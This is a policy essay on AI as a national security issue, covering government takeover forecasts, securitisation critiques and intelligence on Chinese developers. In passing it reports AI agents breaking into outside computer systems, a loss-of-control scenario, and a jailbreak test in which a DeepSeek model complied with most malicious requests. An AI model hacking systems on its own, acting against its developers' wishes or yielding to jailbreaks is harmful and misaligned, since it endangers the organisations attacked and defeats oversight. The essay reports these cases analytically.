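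Information can also get lost after it reaches the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell. A senior one might understand why a model that helps make a virus is dangerous, but see nothing urgent in a model that speeds up AI research. Even if the warning reached the right people, they would have no prepared plan. The authors noted that the government's National Preparedness Report, which surveys the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks.

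To detect problems earlier, they proposed regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading companies, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. They also suggested placing government auditors inside the companies, as American regulators place resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. To respond to emergencies, they wanted an AI emergency preparedness office, agreed danger signs that would trigger action, and regular drills. In the loss-of-control scenario, they thought the government should halt the model's development, secure its weights and gather experts within 48 hours of the warning signs.

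The scenarios are little evidence of how likely any of this is, and the authors did not claim otherwise. They chose events that the government would find hard to detect, so it is unsurprising that they found gaps. But anyone can confirm the gap in the reporting duty from the text of the order, without relying on the scenarios. The proposed interviews would also take few resources relative to the possible harm, so they could be worth holding even if the scenarios are improbable. It is less clear whether employees would speak freely. The paper quotes former staff of AI companies who said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and a worker chosen by management for a monthly interview might be just as cautious.

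### Why partnership needs the companies to be ahead

The case for partnership depends heavily on the premise that a few firms will build advanced AI. If government laboratories could match them, agencies could do the sensitive work themselves. Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect of this in the foreseeable future, because private companies had far more money, staff and experience.

They distinguished checking whether a company's product is dangerous, including when people misuse it, from finding out what a capable enemy could build on purpose. The phrase "AI safety" tends to blur these two jobs. A hostile state might design a model unlike any commercial product and train it on military or criminal data that no company has. Developers had little reason to study this threat, since there was no profit in it, and they lacked the classified information needed to know where to look.

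The paper concluded that governments and companies would have to build and test models designed to do terrible harm, to learn how to counter them. It compared this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous germs in specially protected laboratories. The work would also help intelligence agencies, because a team that had built such a model would know which data, equipment and experiments it required. The team could tell agencies to look for signs of these abroad, which could serve as warning indicators.

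A model built to do harm is itself a target for theft, and a rival that learns of a programme to build one may reasonably suspect that it is meant for attack. Zelikow and colleagues acknowledged that building such models was morally troubling and would need extreme security. They cited researchers at RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, who thought that the strongest level of protection "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance". The companies therefore also needed the government's help to secure their models.

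A memorandum Biden issued in October 2024 had already made the US AI Safety Institute a hub for evaluating national security threats from AI, with authority to do classified work. Zelikow and colleagues wanted a much larger effort, shared with allies, starting with Britain. They warned against relying too much on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", partly because the companies' best researchers came from many countries and would need to believe the work made more than one country safer. They also thought governments now had an interest in the companies' profits, because private investors were paying for abilities that defence would need. That interest, like an agency's reliance on a company's model, could make officials lenient.

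The law also separates partnership from control less clearly than their recommendations do. They read the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to demand reports, as also allowing a president to make firms join a defence partnership and to claim chips, electricity and software ahead of other customers. They also wanted governments to prepare options in case AI began to improve itself rapidly, including "extraordinary measures" to secure the most advanced models.

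### The case for a takeover

Aschenbrenner thought such measures were inevitable. He called it "insane" to expect the government to let a start-up develop superintelligence, and predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be "some form of government AGI project". He thought AI companies might become defence contractors of a sort, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, but he did not expect soldiers to march into them. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The government would keep military applications for itself and let companies sell civilian ones later.

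Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for state involvement was espionage. He believed no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so any American lead would be worthless without the state's help. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He also argued that no chief executive should personally control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that elected governments, courts and armed forces have long experience of restraining such power. He added that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety. He thought regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but could not keep up if AI began to improve itself within months.

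Each of these reasons needs more than the premises that support watching. It is no longer enough that AI could shift military power: it has to be very likely to do so, and soon. Private companies must be unable to protect or govern the technology adequately, and weaker remedies, such as security rules or closer partnership, must be too slow. Finally, the government must be willing to act. Add the premise that a few firms will build the technology, and the conclusion depends on five claims. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all are true at

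0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Officials are more likely to act if AI proves decisive, so the claims are not independent and the true figure would be higher. A government might also take over for some other reason. But the calculation shows why a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Aschenbrenner said that his main claim was descriptive, that a takeover would happen whether or not people liked it. Yet he mostly argued that a takeover would be wise, which supports the forecast only if officials come to agree in time. He relied on precedent to show that they would. In early 2020 American leaders dismissed the coronavirus, and within weeks they had closed much of the country and spent more than 10% of a year's national income. The government had also neglected nuclear research at first and then built the bomb. But a forecast of change that comes "slowly, then all at once" fits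 almost any evidence before the deadline, since official indifference in 2026 would look the same whether the forecast was right or wrong. The nuclear comparison is also weak because the government had few private owners to displace in the 1940s.

He admitted he was not confident the government would manage such a project well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses this problem by proposing seven safety features for a project under direct government control. Putting one organisation in charge may reduce the pressure to race with domestic competitors, but it does not by itself make the models safe.

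Others reached similar conclusions by different routes. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The name suggests state ownership, but Congress could also fund such a programme through contracts with existing companies. Wasil and colleagues treated nationalisation as an emergency option. This would let the government wait for better evidence before doing something so hard to reverse, though it might then act too late to stop a theft. Critics replied to Aschenbrenner that talk of an inevitable race could help bring one about, an objection that *Against Aschenbrenner* bases on securitisation theory.

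### Aschenbrenner's forecast by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to the end of 2028, so it was too early in October 2026 to call it wrong. He had also expected Washington to grow fearful in 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI had hacked important systems by itself. This second forecast held up fairly well, since AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, agencies were testing unreleased models, and the Director of National Intelligence was leading a task force.

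The takeover had not begun. The leading developers were still separate, competing companies, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars for a joint project. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in 2026, expanded oversight of the most advanced models but kept it voluntary and did not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This voluntary oversight was less demanding than the reports Biden had required from developers. The government had also restricted a leading American developer through an export order and a supply-chain designation, which does not look much like the cooperative merger Aschenbrenner described.

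He allowed the project to take several forms, so almost any defence contract could be counted as confirming his prediction. A fair test at the end of 2028 would be whether the leading laboratories had combined their work on the most capable models, their core researchers had moved to secure government-approved sites, and Congress had funded the project on anything like the scale he predicted.

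## The case against treating AI as a national security matter, 2024–2025

Aschenbrenner's essays of June 2024 drew objections within weeks, and over the next year other writers criticised the wider practice of treating AI as a national security matter. Some feared that this would make cooperation between rival states harder, or would help cause the government takeover that Aschenbrenner said he was only predicting. Others thought it would weaken safety rules for both commercial models and those bought by armed forces. Several of these critics thought AI was very dangerous and expected a security race to make it more so, and none of the objections depended on AI being harmless.

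### Threats to humanity and threats to one nation

In July 2024 a critic replied to Aschenbrenner using securitisation theory, a way of analysing whose survival a speaker claims to defend. Aschenbrenner mostly defended the survival of the United States. The critic counted 31 mentions of national security in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of humanity. Aschenbrenner used the word "existential" seven times, once clearly about the danger AI might pose to humanity and three times about a race with China.

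The critic thought this emphasis was dangerous because of historical research by Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023. Sears wanted to explain why states so often fail to protect humanity as a whole. He defined a failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary measures against it, but states do too little to reduce or neutralise the danger. Under this definition, a case still counts as a failure if states sign a treaty that doesn't work.

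Sears examined ten such attempts, which concerned the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause), global warming, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. The critic counted four as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the failures, the great powers had come to see the issue as a matter of national survival and competed when they needed to show restraint.

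The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his dissertation, which studies three of the cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Sears argued that the great powers decide the outcome because no world government can act for humanity. Whether they think in national terms depends on how stable the distribution of power is, the strength and interests of domestic groups, and what leaders believe about the threat.

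Atomic energy shows how the process can go wrong. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. But the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave theirs up. Many of the physicists who campaigned for international control started campaigning only after the Manhattan Project, when they had lost much of their access and influence. The critic expected a secret government AI project to sideline safety researchers in the same way.

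Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The critic also argued that, if so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack before the Americans finished, and that a project of that size would be hard to hide. The same fear might lead both sides to an agreement, which the critic thought would be easier to reach than in 1946 because neither side yet had the weapon it would be giving up.

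The historical cases are a less certain guide to AI, because there are only ten and several overlap. Great-power rivalry may also cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case describing AI differently would achieve little. Sears's own theory allows for this, because in it the framing depends partly on the distribution of power.

Biological weapons also fit the pattern badly. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 partly out of national interest, since they added little to the nuclear arsenal and could give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The Soviet Union then signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. So a national motive contributed to one of the successes, which may not count as a success by Sears's strict measure. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential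 security* that protecting humanity and protecting the nation are distinct but often intertwined aims in nuclear politics.

Unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which industry could replace at a tolerable cost, advanced AI has no substitute. The critic hoped that a pause might still require little sacrifice, because AGI would cost so much that nobody would build it unless governments made it a matter of survival. Private investors have since weakened this argument by paying for much of the work. Sears could not take any of this into account because he defended his dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

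His work therefore gives some reason to expect that the United States and China will struggle to cooperate on AI while each fears the other's lead, but much weaker reason to think that essays like Aschenbrenner's are the cause. Appeals to humanity's survival can also be dangerous, because a government can use them to justify secrecy and force at least as easily as it can use appeals to its own survival. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they ask in their subtitle whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

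### Predictions that help themselves come true

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which they predicted that great powers would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objected to the underlying assumption that security agencies would inevitably take a leading role in AI. He used "securitisation" in a more practical sense than Buzan and his colleagues, to mean the extent to which decisions about an industry have moved from companies and civilian officials to security agencies. He placed the Manhattan Project at the most securitised end of his scale, the internet near the other end, and energy production between them.

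He thought many of those predicting securitisation stood to gain from it. Leading developers could build relationships with government that new competitors would find hard to match. Defence contractors wanted a dependable customer. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. He suspected that others predicted a government takeover mainly as a way of saying that AI would be very important.

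Funders, researchers and officials then prepare for the future these people describe by spending money on security projects and rewriting their proposals in security terms. This makes the prediction look better founded and persuades more people to prepare. Leicht joked about the rush to rename safety institutes; Britain's had become the AI Security Institute the month before. He worried that people would stop asking whether securitisation was a good idea and ask only how to do it well.

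Leicht based his argument that AI would not inevitably become a national security matter mostly on what politicians were doing. American defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although he could easily have made a military case. Chinese leaders were treating AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. Leicht also saw little reason for the American government to step in, because investors were already paying for progress, competition kept the companies working hard, and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted low spending and little interference.

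Trump's early policy fits this description. As late as August 2025, Arnold (2025) complained in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the administration's new AI Action Plan favoured minimal oversight. But within about a year the government had begun its classified tests and moved against a leading American developer. Securitisation came faster than readers of Leicht might have expected.

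He had conceded that he might be wrong about how urgent the security concerns were, and that an external shock could remove the barriers. AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers are a plausible example of such a shock. Executive Order 14409 also selects models by their cyber capabilities, which suggests that officials were responding at least partly to what the models could do. The essays may still have mattered, because an incident does not determine the policy response, and officials in a hurry tend to use the ideas they already have.

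The record is also mixed on who benefits from securitisation. Even if leading developers promoted it to protect their position, the export order and the supply-chain designation both hurt at least one of them. However, the political drawbacks that Leicht described may help explain why much of the oversight in 2026 was voluntary and cheap, and why Congress had funded nothing like Aschenbrenner's project.

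He also gave reasons to resist securitisation even if it was coming. He argued that secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts as uninformed, a worry that became more concrete when Executive Order 14409 classified its threshold for covered models. Foreigners would get less access to the best AI, as later happened under the June 2026 export order, and this inequality might cause conflict. Military competition could encourage developers to cut corners. He thought the change would be irreversible because agencies rarely give up budgets and secrets.

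### Giving up rules to gain speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examined the narrower argument that a country should drop safety rules because they slow it down in a race with its rivals. He called this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He set aside whether the race is real and asked whether the sacrifice would make a country safer even if it is.

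Some opponents of AI regulation cited competition with China or national security. Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law. China's own record on regulation was mixed. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict rules on content.

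The reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that dropping a rule saves g months, that each extra month of lead is worth v to national security, and that the rule would have prevented an expected harm of h. Dropping it makes the country safer only if

g × v > h

Abiri identified three assumptions that supporters must make. The lead must last, or v will be small. The rule must cause a substantial delay, or g will be small. The benefit must also exceed the new dangers, which is the inequality itself.

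To test the first, he used Stanford's AI Index for 2025. In a public ranking where people compare anonymous models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Yet the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity, and American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. He attributed the convergence to cheaper training, published models, researchers changing jobs, and Chinese engineers learning to do more with fewer chips.

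These figures show that a lead can shrink quickly, but they probably exaggerate how much this one did. When two models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between them must shrink even if one is much better at harder work. The figures also end in February 2025. Even a short lead could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner expected. If he was right, v would be enormous for a few months, however quickly the lead disappeared afterwards. Abiri accepted that the value of a temporary lead depends on what a country can do with it.

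Rapid copying is also a problem for his own side. If abilities spread within months, an American rule on American models prevents harm only until someone abroad publishes a comparable model without safeguards, so copying reduces h as well as v. He therefore needs international agreements, or rules that work wherever a model comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Most of his evidence on the delay that rules cause came from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to approval by 40%. The median time for American drug reviews fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. These examples show that good regulation can be much faster than bad regulation, but those who would sacrifice regulation want to compare it with none. He also cited China's mandatory security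 assessment to show that Beijing regulates AI, but it delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, a long time in a race where leads last for months. He reported that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so the delay may shrink as regulators and companies gain experience.

Finally, he asked what happens to security without the rules, looking at three periods based on a timetable that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Senate in 2023. In the first year or so, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. Labels that record where an image came from, duties to disclose how platforms recommend content, and legal liability could all reduce disinformation, but companies have adopted such measures only patchily when not required to. Over one to three years, AI might help more people make biological weapons, and a government that has dismantled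 testing and reporting may not notice. Later, countries racing to build AGI may deploy systems they cannot control. Each country's haste encourages the others to hurry, a pattern researchers have also modelled mathematically, and all of them end up less safe.

This is a strong argument against the extreme view that any gain in speed is worth any loss of safety, but many people who treat AI as a security matter don't hold that view. Aschenbrenner wanted government control, and Biden used a national security law to require developers to report to the government. How officials use the language of security seems to depend largely on which of the three roles they give a developer. If they see the company mainly as an asset in a race with China, rules look like a handicap, but if they see it as a source of danger, they can use the same language to justify new rules. Abiri's objection applies mainly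 to the first case.

### Lower standards for military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that fear of losing a race to China lets armed forces buy and use AI models under weaker standards than other dangerous technology has to meet. Both wrote from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

They began with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and society should decide how many deaths to accept in return for its benefits. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of life. Starr developed this approach during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they see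 no reason why competition with China should exempt AI from the same treatment.

Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular systems. One scale, of safety integrity levels, describes how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. Level 1 allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and level 4 in only 0.001% to 0.01%. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises once a year and society will accept one accident in 5,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in 5,000 uses, or 0.02% of the time, which is level 3. Showing this by testing alone would take about 15,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure, because a system that only just missed the standard would pass that test about 5% of the time:

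(1 − 0.0002)¹⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the general tests that AI companies favour because trials must resemble the real use. A high score on a set of puzzles is a poor guide to how often a model will misidentify a target. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions rather than testing vehicles in general.

Critics also accused AI companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning. A "safety case" is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Google DeepMind used the term for something that helps set safety targets, though engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets a target someone else has set. "Red-teaming" in computer security means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI it usually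 means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An official who knows the older meanings may think a product has passed a much harder test than it has.

Their main American example was Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence. It tested general capabilities and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which gave few details of how it would test systems. They contrasted this with a warning from the Navy's chief information officer that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and were unsuitable for operations. They also cited an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were near a target in Gaza from mobile phone signals, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

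The Israeli case shows what can go wrong when an army relies on a poorly designed estimate, but it is weak evidence about American procurement. The American evidence shows that testing was thin, but not that the race with China was the reason. Armies have rushed new equipment into use for many other reasons. The safety scale is also hard to apply to some uses of AI. A model that summarises reports does not clearly work or fail at a single moment, so someone would first have to decide what counts as a failure and how much harm each failure does.

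A commander might also ask how the model compares with the tired analyst it would replace. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to measure AI's failures separately, but the comparison still matters. If people make more deadly mistakes than the model in the same job, refusing to use it also leads to avoidable deaths.

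They treated the possibility that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes as speculative and impossible to verify. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 weakened this part of their argument by giving agencies good reason to test for such behaviour. The break-ins also strengthen the case for knowing how a model behaves in the setting where an agency will use it.

### Replies to the critics

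Securitisation theory can overstate how much threats depend on language. The critic of July 2024 imagined a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in the country next door, and a missile from the same state that kills five. The neighbour might well bomb the missile site but would hardly bomb the power station, which the critic took to show that people construct security threats. But much of the difference is real, because a missile also reveals hostile intent and makes further attacks more likely. Similarly, a foreign service that steals model weights has them whether or not anyone calls the theft a national security matter.

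Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued that AI companies cannot defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. He relied heavily on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the industry. The report described attacks that could disable a data centre for less than $20,000, and a way to work out the design of a small model from the power its hardware uses. His claim that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets was less certain, but the weaknesses are worth fixing even if nobody has exploited them yet.

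Security agencies such as the FBI and the NSA also have cleared staff, secure buildings and long experience of foreign spies, which a civilian regulator would take years to acquire. A bill that Arnold supported would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a guide to protecting advanced AI.

The critics could accept much of this. The one who replied to Aschenbrenner favoured better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights, but thought governments could achieve both through ordinary politics, just as the FBI can help a bank without the government taking over banking. The disagreement is over how strictly governments should control the most capable models. Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and require transparency and safety tests for medium-risk ones. Developers of the riskiest models would need government-audited data centres and security clearances for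 staff, and the government would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He proposed this despite having written extensively about the harm done by excessive secrecy.

Classifying the science would bring AI much closer to the nuclear system of 1946. Outside scientists could no longer check what the government and the companies told them, which is the problem Leicht feared. Whether the secrecy is worth that loss depends on how much it would slow foreign rivals and how many mistakes outsiders would have caught. Both are hard to estimate, which is a reason to try guards, audits and staff checks first.

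### What would count for and against each objection

Failed talks between the United States and China would be weak evidence for the argument based on Sears, because people who think rivalry makes cooperation impossible however AI is described also expect failure. Better evidence would come from a country whose leaders changed how they described AI while the balance of power stayed the same. If the argument is right, starting to describe AI as a matter of national survival should weaken joint safety work and push safety researchers out of decisions. A working agreement with inspections between two governments that both still called AI a matter of national survival would be strong evidence against the argument.

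If Leicht is right, security measures will follow the spread of predictions, even without new evidence of danger, and will benefit the people who made those predictions. Measures that came soon after a serious incident and dealt with what had gone wrong would suggest that officials were responding mainly to the danger itself. His claim about irreversibility is easier to test. He was too pessimistic if officials lift an export restriction or a supply-chain designation once the original reason for it has gone, and right if they keep it and find new reasons.

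If Abiri is right, we can expect the governments that talk most about winning to remove safety duties, their rivals to do the same, and none of them to gain a lasting lead. If security officials introduced binding safety tests, that would be evidence that talking about AI in security terms can also lead to rules. Voluntary tests would be weaker evidence because nobody has to comply with them.

Khlaaf and Myers West would expect agencies to approve models based on general scores and red-teaming, without deciding how often a model may fail in each use. An agency could prove them wrong by setting a failure-rate limit for each use, testing models against it, and rejecting a popular model that failed. Much of this would happen in secret, so the first public evidence may well come from an accident, a leak or an inquiry by Congress.

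## Watching foreign AI developers, 2025–2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, an AI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on several tests, and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. The Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows Chuck Schumer telling the Senate on 27 January that people were calling the announcement AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

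Agencies' work on DeepSeek is mostly classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much they knew. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024. But senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the models had surprised them, which suggests nobody had warned them what DeepSeek had achieved. The Cipher Brief article, an opinion piece, lists signs anyone could have found. Chinese newspapers had profiled the company since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. Its home city, Hangzhou, had China's largest programme for subsidising AI developers' computing, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had also written about DeepSeek's abilities.

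Most of these signs look stronger in hindsight than they were. Many Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders, flattering press and local subsidies, and an analyst who warned about all of them would mostly have been wrong. The SemiAnalysis articles are better evidence of a missed opportunity, because they discussed what DeepSeek could do.

Senator Mark Warner had for years been pressing the intelligence agencies to watch Chinese technology. As chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he asked them at a hearing in April 2021 to develop "the ability to look into where China is rising", according to Roll Call's *Senators press spy agencies to focus on China's technological advances* (2021). Newsio's *‘Terrifying’* (2025) reports that he still wanted more spying on Chinese companies in December 2025, though his main example was BGI, a company that collects DNA.

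The Cipher Brief article similarly criticises agencies for still spending most of their effort on traditional threats. It proposes a larger centre for economic and technological intelligence under the Director of National Intelligence, and regular public assessments of important technologies. It also calls for looser rules on talking to American companies, whose engineers often understand foreign models best. Intelligence experts must pass a demanding review before contacting those engineers, because their agencies treat the conversation as foreign intelligence collection.

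### What outsiders can see

Advanced chips are an especially useful early sign, because a developer usually needs tens of thousands of them before it can train a leading model. In February 2026 Joshua Rudd, Trump's nominee to lead the NSA, agreed that China was "aggressively seeking" such chips to speed up its development of AI-enhanced weapons, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Trade records show only legal purchases. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), reports that DeepSeek apparently used Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States restricts from export to China. Smuggling investigations can therefore make estimates of a developer's chips more accurate, as well as enforce the law. Defense One (2026) reported that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wanted the government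 to be "much more aggressive" about these investigations.

Even an accurate count of chips does not show what they are for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold gives the example that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence.

Data centres are harder to hide than chips because they are large, give off a lot of heat and need heavy power lines. In July 2025, the private intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published the addresses, computing capacity and main stakeholders of 207 Chinese AI data centres, including one about 30 yards underwater (The Washington Times, 2025).

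An analyst can use a data centre's power supply to estimate what it could train. Suppose that a site draws 75 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts. The site then holds about 50,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would take

10²⁶ / (50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 58 days

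These are round figures for illustration, but the calculation shows where such estimates go wrong. If the developer finds a method that needs a quarter of the computation for the same result, the run takes about two weeks, with no change visible from outside the building. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a developer might split one training run among several sites.

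Hiring and travel can reveal a project's direction before there is a product. A laboratory that recruits chip designers may be planning its own hardware. One whose staff stop attending foreign conferences may be hiding something, or it may just be short of money or afraid that competitors will poach its researchers.

Publications are often the best source on new methods. Researchers publish to win credit and attract colleagues, and their papers may describe improvements that no satellite could detect. But papers appear late and leave things out, and researchers may exaggerate. When a laboratory stops publishing, analysts know that its policy has changed but lose their best source on its work.

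Analysts can test a released model directly, and if its developer publishes the weights, they can do so on their own computers without the developer finding out. The results show the minimum the developer can do, since it may have a better model that it has not released. They can also understate what the released model can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that further training and better software around a model can extend its abilities considerably, in ways its developers do not fully foresee.

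Thousands of new accounts asking an American model systematic questions suggest distillation, meaning that someone is collecting the answers to train another model. Agencies depend on the American developer to report this traffic, because the government normally does not see it. A foreign model that phrases its answers like an American one is weaker evidence, because the internet is full of American models' output and a developer can train on it by accident. The House committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. If so, R1's test scores are a poorer measure of how well DeepSeek could do without American models to learn from.

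Governments most need to know about unreleased models and unpublished methods, which remain the hardest things to observe. An agency can learn about them from a recruited employee or an intercepted message, but few people may know the details, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. Analysts who rely on visible signs will probably underestimate a developer whose methods are unusually good.

### What American officials concluded

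On 18 March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its annual threat assessment. It calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It credits China's progress to a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and partnerships abroad, and says AI has influenced targeting in recent wars. The assessment covers AI much more extensively than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, mostly as something that worsens other threats. But it barely mentions disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024.

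A ranking like "most capable competitor" is hard to prove wrong. The estimates of the Soviet bomb gave dates, so it was clear in 1949 that they had failed. A comparable estimate for AI would give the number of months China was behind, the tasks on which it was behind, and the analysts' level of confidence. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites outside assessments that put China's open models roughly three to six months behind the best American ones. That figure excludes unreleased models from either country.

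CAISI has published more precise comparisons. In September 2025 it reported on tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The task results help show who is ahead, but the jailbreak results don't, because a developer with weak safeguards could still lead. They indicate the danger to anyone who uses the model or suffers its misuse.

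The Pentagon keeps a public list of companies that it considers Chinese military companies. In January 2025 it added Tencent, an AI developer and one of China's largest technology companies. Tencent called the listing a mistake. The House committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had listed. American buyers can learn from the list which companies officials suspect of military ties, but not how good those companies' models are.

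### How China treats its own developers

The Chinese government also treats its AI developers as assets to protect. In early 2025 the press reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek was restricting some employees' travel. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, complied with Chinese export rules.

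The Chinese government can also direct these companies in ways that American law makes difficult. Arnold writes that Chinese firms must assist the state whenever it asks, and that China places far fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence. The House committee says DeepSeek manipulates its models' answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.

These controls make the companies harder to watch. A researcher who never leaves China is harder for a foreign agency to approach and has fewer chances to mention unpublished work to colleagues abroad. The controls may also hurt China, since its researchers learn less about foreign work. Arnold thinks American laboratories are much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so China may have a clearer view of American progress than the United States has of China's. Foreign agencies can partly make up for this by examining the many models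 that leading Chinese developers publish.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using this kind of monitoring to deter governments from racing to build superintelligence. They expected that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing ahead. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, although it relies on the threat of stopping a project in advance rather than retaliating after an attack.

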